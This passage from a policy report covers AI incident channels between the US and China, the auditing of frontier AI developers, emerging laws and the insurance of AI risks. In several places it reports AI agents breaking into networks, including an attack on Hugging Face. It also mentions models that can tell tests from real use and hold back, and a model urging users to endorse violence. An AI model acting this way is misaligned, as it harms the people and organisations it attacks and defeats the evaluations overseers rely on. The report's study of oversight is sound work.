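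The United States and China have tried to set up an emergency channel since 2023. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But the two countries agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The idea of a channel came back in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments.

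The United States and China announced an agreement in late September, after President Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, in which they promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, and little else. The American statement uses the term SI where the Chinese one uses AI. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not give a start date or specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

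Experts disagree about how serious an AI incident should be before the US and China warn each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. The lower threshold would give the two governments regular practice with the channel, which they would need in a crisis, but it would also oblige them to admit embarrassing failures to a rival.

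Triolo adds that each government first has to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise Washington could learn from Beijing that an American AI agent was inside a Chinese network. Beijing might not believe even a prompt warning, because a spy agency would also claim that a deliberate intrusion was an accident. The technical details that would make the warning believable could reveal what the model can do.

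The channel was not yet working by mid-November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described it as under development.

### Signs that a plan will fail

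An emergency plan is unlikely to work well if nobody knows who may order a shutdown. Services Australia's executives discussed the effects of taking their statistics portal offline before agreeing to do it, and that discussion would be much harder for a payments system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises organisations to name one executive accountable for AI risks, and to have the board accept in advance that online services will sometimes go down briefly for repairs. The person on duty at night can then act without calling a meeting.

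Contact lists go out of date without anyone noticing, because nobody uses them until an emergency. OpenAI's email reached a working address, but one meant for tips from the public. The remedy is to call every number on the list a few times a year, including at night, and replace the ones that fail.

Many plans assume that the developer will cooperate. Only a developer can carry out most of the government playbook, and it is voluntary. The TechRadar article, by an executive at a security company, counts about 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October. About half affected outsiders, none of whom was training or testing an agent, so the playbook was not written for them. Victims need their own logs, stored where an agent can't alter them, and, like Hugging Face, their own way to cancel the agent's access. Police may not help either. Australia's federal police did not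 open an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The plan's containment step doesn't work for openly released models, because the developer can't recall them. Responders can only stop the copies involved in an attack, by finding the computers that run them and persuading or compelling their owners to act. The owner will often be a cloud provider, so cloud providers' emergency numbers belong on the contact list along with the developer's.

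## Setting standards and auditing developers

People responding to an AI emergency depend on safeguards the developer put in place earlier, which few outsiders can check. Standards and audits should make it possible for more of them to do so. Governments have agreed on many principles, from the Bletchley Declaration to the G7's code of conduct, but the Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* points out that governments have paid much less attention to building institutions that can apply them.

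### From a principle to a penalty

The principle that AI models should not endanger essential services is too vague for anyone to check. Someone has to turn it into a specific requirement, for instance that a developer may not release a model able to break into a defended company network without human help. Someone then has to devise a test and find an auditor who can run it or check the developer's own results. Finally, a bad result has to have consequences for the developer, such as a delayed release or a fine.

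Technical standards should specify what is required and how to test for it, but so far they are patchy. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. A developer can be certified as doing these things, but the certificate doesn't show whether its newest model can break into a network. Europe's standards bodies were late with the standards for high-risk AI systems, which was one reason the EU postponed its rules for those systems.

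According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the Appia Foundation will turn international standards into criteria an assessor can check. OpenAI helped found Appia, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Suppose one company trains a model, another runs it in a data centre and a third builds it into software for hospitals. If assessors check all three against the same criteria, a hospital can reuse their findings instead of repeating the assessments. But OpenAI gains if the criteria suit the safeguards it already has. Appia could reduce this conflict of interest by giving buyers and independent assessors a real say in what it publishes.

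### Checking that a model can't do something

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't break into a defended company network unaided. One successful break-in would disprove the claim, but failed attempts can't prove it, because the auditor may have used the wrong tools or stopped too soon.

OpenAI has published a playbook on what outside evaluators should disclose: which system they tested, what tools and computing resources it had, how they tried to bring out its abilities, and how they checked the results. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains that this matters because the same model can get different scores on the same test, and nobody can tell why if the testers didn't record the conditions. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 members, developed a common format for recording them, which CAISI has adopted.

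The auditor also needs a version of the model without its refusals, because otherwise she can't tell whether it is unable to carry out an attack or is only refusing to. Refusals are often fragile. The research group FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when testers asked it to directly. Since some models can distinguish tests from real use, the auditor should read the model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back. If the developer plans to release the weights, the auditor should also retrain the model as an attacker might.

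The auditor also has to decide how many times the model should attempt a break-in. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time will still fail ten times in a row in about 6% of cases, so ten failures are weak evidence that it can't break in. A hundred failures are much stronger evidence, but a model with a 3% success rate would still fail every time in about 5% of such tests. A criminal who made 1,000 attempts with that model could expect about 30 break-ins. These figures assume that the criminal's targets and tools resemble the auditor's.

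Testing also takes time. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt lasts two days and the auditor can run ten at once. Then 100 attempts take 20 days, which is two-thirds of the 30 days that the US government may get under the June 2026 executive order, and the auditor still has to investigate any odd results.

The auditor can certify only that this version of the model failed 100 attempts on this network, with these tools and this budget. The developer may soon train the model further, or somebody may write a better tool for it. Her finding should therefore expire, and the developer should have to tell her about any substantial change.

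### What happened to the Orange Book

The US government tried something similar for computers in 1983, when the Defense Department published criteria for judging whether a system was secure. The document, which was called the Orange Book because of its cover, sorted systems into classes. A system at C2, one of the lower classes, had to make each user log in individually and keep a record of what they did. At A1, the highest class, the maker also had to prove mathematically that the design followed the security rules. Government evaluators reviewed the systems without charging the makers.

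The criteria were much more precise than anything that exists for frontier models, but the reviews were too slow. Microsoft began selling Windows NT 4.0 in 1996, but it didn't get its C2 rating until late 1999, shortly before Windows 2000 replaced it. The rating for an earlier version, NT 3.5, covered only computers without a network connection, so it no longer applied once a customer connected the computer to an office network.

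Buyers also had too little reason to wait for a rating. Federal policy called for C2 protection on many government computers by 1992, but agencies still could and did buy unrated products. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation spent years on a system meant for the A1 class and cancelled it in 1990 before it went on sale. Steven Lipner, who worked on it, tells the story in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015).

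The evaluators later trained companies' own staff to vouch for updates, so a new version could keep its rating without a full review. In the late 1990s the United States and its allies moved to a shared system, the Common Criteria, in which makers pay approved private laboratories to test their products. This increased testing capacity, but the maker chooses the laboratory and largely decides which security claims it will test.

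A three-year review would be too slow to be useful for AI, because the best freely downloadable models are only months behind the frontier. One solution is to give evaluators standing access so they can start testing before a model is finished. Another is to audit the company instead of each model. A yearly audit of how a developer tests its models stays relevant when the next model appears, though it reveals less about any one model.

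### Who should do the checking

Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI don't depend on fees from the developers they test, and they can draw on secret intelligence about weapons. OpenAI writes that its work with the two institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems. But both test models only with the developer's consent. Founders Pledge, a charity that funds work on these risks, says they are small teams that need outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates. It also thinks political support for AISI has weakened. Founders Pledge isn't a neutral observer, because it funds a British think tank's campaign to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. But the dismissal of the entire Cyber Safety Review Board in 2025 shows how quickly a government can abandon such a body.

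Private auditors could do more of the work, but the company being audited usually chooses and pays them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so an unfavourable audit would have put both fees at risk. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts.

Illinois has tried to limit this problem in its new AI law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor has to list any conflicts of interest in the report, and the lead auditor has to sign it. These rules help, but the developer still picks the auditor and can pick a more agreeable one next year.

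There is good evidence that taking the choice of auditor away from the company works. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Normally each factory hired its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Rechecking an AI audit would cost more, because a model's abilities are harder to measure than smoke, but the incentives are the same. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law. If it amended the law, it could collect audit fees in the same way and assign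 the auditors itself.

Auditors may also go easy on a company they hope to work for. An early version of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the official summary of the final version, which mentions only a ban on seeking or negotiating such a job during the audit. The weaker rule has a practical justification. Few people understand frontier models, and many of them have worked for a developer or may want to, so a long ban could leave nobody to do the audits. But an auditor who can apply as soon as the audit ends still has a reason to be lenient.

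Another approach is for the state to approve verification bodies and let companies choose among them. California's SB 813 began this way in 2025. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a developer whose model was certified by an approved private body would have had immunity from civil claims for harm the model caused. This would have given developers a strong reason to take part, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Victims would have borne the losses from the certifier's mistakes. By 2026, a California Senate press release described the bill as a "voluntary flexible framework". Without immunity, a voluntary scheme needs some other reward, such as customers or insurers who ask for the certificate.

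Evaluators could also work inside the developer all year. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). These evaluators can see models that the developer uses only internally. An internal model ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and an annual auditor might have arrived months too late.

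Embedded evaluators may come to think like the developers they evaluate. American bank regulators keep examiners in the largest banks full-time, and a review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned in 2009 found its examiners too deferential to the banks. It would help to rotate evaluators regularly, have outside organizations employ them, and give them the right to publish without the developer's permission. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had outside employers, but OpenAI could still remove non-public information from their report.

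Such a pledge is hard to judge until the company names the evaluators and says what they may see and publish. Amodei had also called for coordination within the industry and between countries. Less than three months later, Trager (2026) wrote in Foreign Affairs that both chief executives' calls for treaties and government action on the pace of AI had largely gone unheeded.

Finally, someone needs the power to act on what auditors find. Amodei has proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground aircraft. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, outsiders would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The authorities could block a release and set fines based on revenue.

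Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a different proposal on 14 July 2026: a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The industry would fund it, so it could pay salaries that attract experts, which government institutes struggle to do. But FINRA has thousands of member firms, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, so any one of them could have a lot of influence over a regulator that depends on their money. A compulsory levy would make this less likely.

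### What is binding

By the end of 2026 only some of these arrangements had legal force, and several of the laws had not taken effect.

| Measure | What it provides | Is it binding? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission can demand information, test models and fine developers | Yes | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits of large frontier developers | Yes | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
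| California SB 813 | State approval of independent verification organisations | Only on the state and the organisations; voluntary for developers | State must act by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | A public register of AI auditors | Yes, for auditors | 1 January 2029 |
| US executive order | Government tests of hacking ability before release | On federal agencies | Signed 2 June 2026 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | No | Signed 29 September 2026 |
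| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | No | Made in September 2026 |
| Appia specifications | Criteria for assessors | No, unless a law or contract adopts them | In preparation |

The EU has the strongest powers. Founders Pledge calls its AI Office the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over frontier AI. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can test a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Office needs people who can run the tests. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI and Apart Research $700,000 to develop manipulation tests for the office. The office relied on charity for one of its tests weeks before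 its powers began, so it will probably not examine every model thoroughly.

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York had already made developers publish information about how they manage risk. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift towards having outsiders verify such information.

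SB 315 applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. Once a year, an auditor examines the developer's internal controls and checks whether it has substantially complied with the law's rules on the framework and related disclosures.

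Under the law, the developer defines the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous. In the break-in example, the auditor would check that the developer ran the tests it had promised, but wouldn't have to run any herself. A developer could set its thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them and still pass the audit by following its framework. Outsiders could at least criticise the thresholds, since the framework is public.

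The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer may require her to read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes or copies, which protects secrets but makes it hard to check her work later. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The attorney general also gets a redacted copy, so the official who decides whether to sue might not see everything the auditor wrote. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators amended the audit rules partly in response to concerns from Anthropic, and moved the start from 2027 to 2028.

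The fines are small. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to need an audit, and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the fines. A developer might worry more about the published findings, especially if customers and insurers read them.

California has built part of an auditing system but does not require frontier developers to use it. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after the Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6. The state's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to set up a way to choose verification organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also convene working groups to help identify standards, according to the official summary on CalMatters.

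The governor signed AB 1405 on the same day. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an AI audit covered by the law must first register. The public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the state can remove offenders from the register. Registration makes auditors easier to hold to account but doesn't prove they are competent. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the law's independence and reporting rules under certain conditions, presumably because their own board already regulates them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* lists industry associations among the opponents of an earlier version.

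Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, announced the company's support for both bills on 9 September, after the legislature had passed them and on the day the governor signed them, so the endorsement can't have made much difference. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, admits that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills it was now supporting, and attributes the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

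OpenAI would still prefer federal rules, so that one standard governs assessors' qualifications and their access to sensitive information. In June it proposed that Congress require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models, and that a comprehensive federal law then override state laws on the same risks. A single standard would save auditors a lot of duplicated work, but Congress could replace the Illinois audit with something weaker. The Illinois law lets developers follow a federal rule instead only if it requires substantially equivalent audits.

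For now, the federal government relies mostly on developers' cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June directs the government to test frontier models before release, but only for hacking ability. Executive orders instruct federal agencies and can bind companies only when a statute backs them.

The White House accord is broader and weaker. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and Forbes. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that announces an external auditor takes on some risk, because customers and shareholders will notice if the auditor resigns. The accord could also give Congress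 a starting point for a law.

### An international standards body

A developer can escape a national rule by moving abroad, and a country that regulates alone may fear falling behind its rivals. To address these problems, Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a new international body in December 2026. It would set safety standards for AI and certify countries whose laws meet them, but it would not inspect companies. Its members would trade AI technology only with certified countries.

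The idea goes back to Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), who proposed certifying whole jurisdictions, as international bodies for aviation and shipping do. The closest model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration rather than a treaty. It assesses whether a country's laws and regulators are adequate and publicly lists the countries that fall short. Banks avoid countries on its blacklist because a mistake could lead to billions in fines and the loss of access to dollars. According to Trager, the FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

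An AI body could demand that each country require outside evaluations of its developers and strict supervision whenever AI systems build their successors. It could update its rules quickly, as the FATF did within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. Members could refuse to sell uncertified countries what they need to build AI, such as chip-making machines from the Netherlands and memory chips from South Korea. Trager thinks governments could set the body up in months and that the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did.

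In May, Fortune (2026) published a similar argument for the financial model: states developed nuclear weapons at identifiable sites, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial computers all over the world.

It isn't clear that trade limits would give the body enough leverage. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* points to American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Within a year of the United States tightening them, the Chinese company SMIC was making Huawei phone chips that the restrictions should have kept it from making. A country cut off by many suppliers at once would find the limits harder to get around than China did when the United States acted. But trade limits do nothing about open-weight models. And if the United States stayed out, members would have to give up the American models their own hospitals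 and banks use.

Trager also argues that compliance would be easy to verify, since anyone can read a country's laws. But reading the laws doesn't show whether anyone follows them, and most of Australia's government bodies didn't follow even their own country's cybersecurity rules. Trager would add data from cloud providers and information from developers. This would help, but the body checking compliance would have to trust whoever supplied it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) instead proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the big AI companies in the United States and China. The auditors would learn far more, but both governments would have to let outsiders examine technology they consider vital to their security.

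A blacklist could hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Trager notes that even the FATF's milder grey list raises costs and stifles investment in the countries on it. A poor country with no AI regulator might fail certification even if it has no frontier developers, and its hospitals could lose access to the models they need to defend themselves. Exempting defensive uses, or helping such countries write the laws, would make the scheme fairer.

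Smaller countries could start without either superpower. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* mentions a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, make testing and independent audits a condition of selling AI in their markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Their approach relies on developers' desire for customers, so it would not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

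## Insuring AI risks

Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for its first violation of the state's audit law. An insurer could make the same violation far more expensive by raising the developer's premium or refusing coverage. But companies buy liability insurance because victims can make them pay. The Institute for Law & AI therefore argues, in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), that insurance probably won't work without liability.

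Usually a victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the victim only has to prove that the company caused the harm. American states introduced a similar rule for workplace injuries in the 1910s. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, and Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, credits insurers' inspectors and safety engineers with much of that decline. Factories were changing in other ways too, so it is uncertain how much insurers contributed.

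### What insurers do besides paying claims

In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurer in Philadelphia, a fast-growing city of tightly packed wooden houses. According to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, the insurer spread methods of preventing fires and encouraged people to build in brick. A homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbours, but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house, so it has more reason than any one owner to pay for fire safety.

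An insurer can charge careless clients more, or make precautions a condition of cover. It also sees claims from many clients, so it can learn which precautions work. Insurers sometimes pay for research that no client would fund alone. For example, American car insurers fund an institute that rates car safety. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the institute's ratings stay honest because insurers lose money if the ratings are wrong. An auditor whom an AI developer picks and pays does not have this financial incentive.

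The usual objection to insurance is moral hazard, which means that people take more risks when somebody else will pay. Trout accepts this but argues that insurance can still reduce harm if the client was already too careless. He thinks frontier developers are too careless because they are racing each other and would go bankrupt before paying for a true catastrophe.

### The price of a rare disaster

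Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. The expected cost is $10 million a year.

If an AI developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, insuring it costs $10 million a year on average in claims. Insuring a thousand hospitals that each have a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 million loss costs the same. If the hospitals' losses are independent, there is at least a 99.5% chance that no more than 19 will claim in a given year, so an insurer with $19 million can almost always pay. The developer's insurer would need $10 billion to pay a claim.

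Now suppose the insurer's estimate of the probability is wrong by a factor of ten. A regulator requires it to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, roughly the European standard. Investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that capital at risk. The table excludes expenses and profit.

| True annual chance | Expected cost | Capital the rule requires | Premium under the rule | Premium if the insurer holds the full $10 billion |
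|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | None | $1 million | $501 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | None | $10 million | $510 million |
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | $10 billion | $600 million | $600 million |

If the chance is really 1 in 100, the right premium is 60 times higher, because the insurer must hold enough capital to survive a disaster with that probability. An insurer that believed the lower figure would have collected $10 million and held no capital to cover the disaster. It could hold the full $10 billion from the start to be safe, but then almost all of the premium would pay for that capital, and the developer's precautions would barely change the price. Cutting the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would save the developer less than 2%.

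Trout writes that in the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government report estimated one in 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right, so the government's estimate was off by a factor of about 50. This suggests that insurers can estimate such risks well, but AI models change far faster than reactors did, which may make their risks harder to estimate.

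### What cyber insurance achieved

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to work out how to expand cyber insurance. It hoped that insurers would learn which precautions worked and reward companies for taking them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, describe how that hope failed. The market grew and helped companies pay for lawsuits and repairs, but insurers did little to improve their clients' security.

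Cyber insurers mostly relied on long questionnaires. A company could honestly answer that it required a second proof of identity at login, having forgotten to switch this on for some old accounts. Checking properly would have taken money and expertise, and insurers were competing for customers in a growing market. Most set prices by a client's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security was unlikely to get a lower premium. In 2019 and 2020, a surge of ransomware claims surprised insurers, and they raised prices sharply.

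Insurers didn't learn as much from claims as the department had hoped, either. Victims can use a detailed breach report in court, so insurers had a reason not to collect one. Trout, who is much more optimistic about insurance, agrees that lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the client. In 2022, ten years after the meeting, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents to the government.

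More recent evidence is more encouraging. According to Trout, insurers now scan clients' systems continuously and have agreed on some precautions to demand, including two-factor authentication. Cyber insurance is also profitable, but that only shows that insurers charge enough overall to cover their costs. Showing that insurance made companies safer would require comparing attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones, which neither article does.

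Insurers can test an AI model cheaply before covering it, which they could not do with early cyber risks. But simultaneous claims, already a problem in cyber insurance, are a greater danger with AI. Thousands of companies rely on a handful of models, so one fault could produce claims from all of them at once. In the hospital example, a shared fault could raise claims from $19 million to $1 billion.

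### What companies could buy in 2026

Most insurance for AI harms in 2026 was accidental. The broker Aon estimated that over 90% of the AI risk that insurers covered was "silent", meaning that the policy didn't mention AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers that never meant to cover AI hadn't charged for it, and many were trying to stop covering it.

Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One stops a company's general liability policy from covering injury and property damage arising from generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the definition of generative AI, which covers any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including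 text and code. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file, so the count doesn't show how many customers have lost cover.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to go elsewhere. Marsh has a commercial interest here, since brokers earn their living by finding cover, but others also worry about insurers excluding AI. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) calls for government action to help build a proper AI insurance market.

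The attack on Hugging Face shows how uneven existing insurance cover is. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, finds that a typical cyber policy could pay the victim of such an attack, because it covers unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. The company whose agents attacked would have more trouble claiming, because its cyber policy might not cover harm to others and its professional liability policy would generally require someone to show that the company had done something wrong.

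Specialist policies are starting to fill gaps in smaller companies' insurance. Cowbell plans to sell one to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027, covering AI agents that exceed their authority, expose data or misdirect payments, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. But a policy's definitions can limit its coverage. Bloomberg Law found policies that cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others that exclude systems whose workings the buyer can't explain, which could rule out most modern AI.

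Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025) reports that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, tests companies' AI agents against its own safety standard, AIUC-1, and that the results determine whether a company can get cover and at what price. Cyber insurers long failed to link price to safety in this way.

The biggest developers can't buy nearly enough cover. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors cost $1.5 billion, 30 times as much, though a policy for model errors might not have covered it. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said that the big developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that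 the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, in a filing quoted by National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

### A mutual owned by the developers

If nobody will insure AI developers, they could insure each other. On 22 September 2026, Rajiv Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist proposed a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own, in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026). They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, with no expert inquiry into what went wrong. A mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research.

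Under the mutual described in Trout's January essay, members would pay premiums based on how risky they were and how much AI they developed and deployed. The mutual could require precautions before covering a member, monitor the member and raise its premium if it became less careful. No member would control the board. The mutual would be well suited to funding safety research, because a developer that pays for a safety discovery alone bears the whole cost while its competitors share the benefit.

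Incident reviews might help most. Every member of the mutual would help pay for the next accident, so each would want to know why the last one happened. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the mutual could require members to answer its questions to stay insured, whereas METR's investigators had to negotiate over their questions.

The precedent is American nuclear power, where Trout credits insurers with some of the industry's large improvement in safety. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by plant operators, mainly covers damage to their own plants. Reddy, a blogger on AI policy, explains the separate system that covers harm to the public. Operators first buy as much cover as they can from a pool of ordinary insurers. If an accident costs more than that, every operator has to contribute, including those that did nothing wrong. This gave operators a strong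 reason to watch each other, and they set up their own body to do so.

An AI mutual would have to cover harm to outsiders, so it needs something closer to that second system. Another model is the shipowners' mutuals, which have insured claims by third parties for well over a century and cover most of the world's ocean-going tonnage. But a shipping mutual can spread a loss over thousands of ships, while a frontier AI mutual might have only five or six members. If five members split a $10 billion loss equally, each would pay $2 billion.

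A mutual also has to be worth joining. A company as rich as Google can set aside its own money and avoid having competitors inspect its work. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal that would change this incentive by making frontier developers jointly responsible for damages that an insolvent competitor can't pay. Google would then have an interest in its competitors' safety whether or not it joined a mutual.

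All three proponents have a commercial interest in the subject. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, and Trout is a researcher there, although he says he finished the research behind his January essay before joining. AIUC sells the standards, tests and risk models that a mutual would need. Their proposal is still useful, but developers should be free to buy those services elsewhere.

### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

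Insurers have no past AI catastrophes to learn from. They had a similar problem with terrorism. Insurers paid $32.5 billion for the attacks of September 2001, and many then stopped covering terrorism or limited their cover. Some building projects stalled because banks wouldn't lend without terrorism cover. Congress responded in 2002 with a programme under which the government shares very large losses with insurers.

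*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying one part of that programme, the annual "data call". The US Treasury writes a detailed scenario and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware takes down a large cloud provider for up to a week. Each insurer calculates the losses on its own policies, how much it would bear itself, and how much the government would pay. The Treasury receives only combined, anonymous results. All but the smallest insurers in the programme have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond.

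For AI, the scenario could be an agent that disables hospital software across the country. Insurers would have to check how many of their policies would pay, including those that don't mention AI. The government would learn which industries had no cover. Carpenter et al. put the terrorism programme's costs at $4 million to $7 million a year, whereas in one model an attack on nuclear plants causes more than $240 billion in losses.

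Critics reply that an AI disaster could be global, with one failure setting off others, so its losses could be much harder to estimate than those from a bomb. Carpenter and colleagues answer that many of the consequences would be familiar. An insurer can estimate the cost of a hospital closing for a week whether AI or a flood closes it. They also point out that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in late 2001, but a private market now exists. The federal guarantee probably did much to create that market, so its existence shouldn't be attributed to the data call alone.

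The exercise also estimates only how much a disaster would cost if it happened, not how likely it is, and a premium depends on both. In the earlier example, it could establish that the loss is $10 billion but not whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. It might still reduce that uncertainty indirectly. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), the theory behind the proposal, argues that the main obstacle is that analysts haven't thought of many of the possible disasters, and so can't assign them probabilities.

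### When the loss is too big to pay

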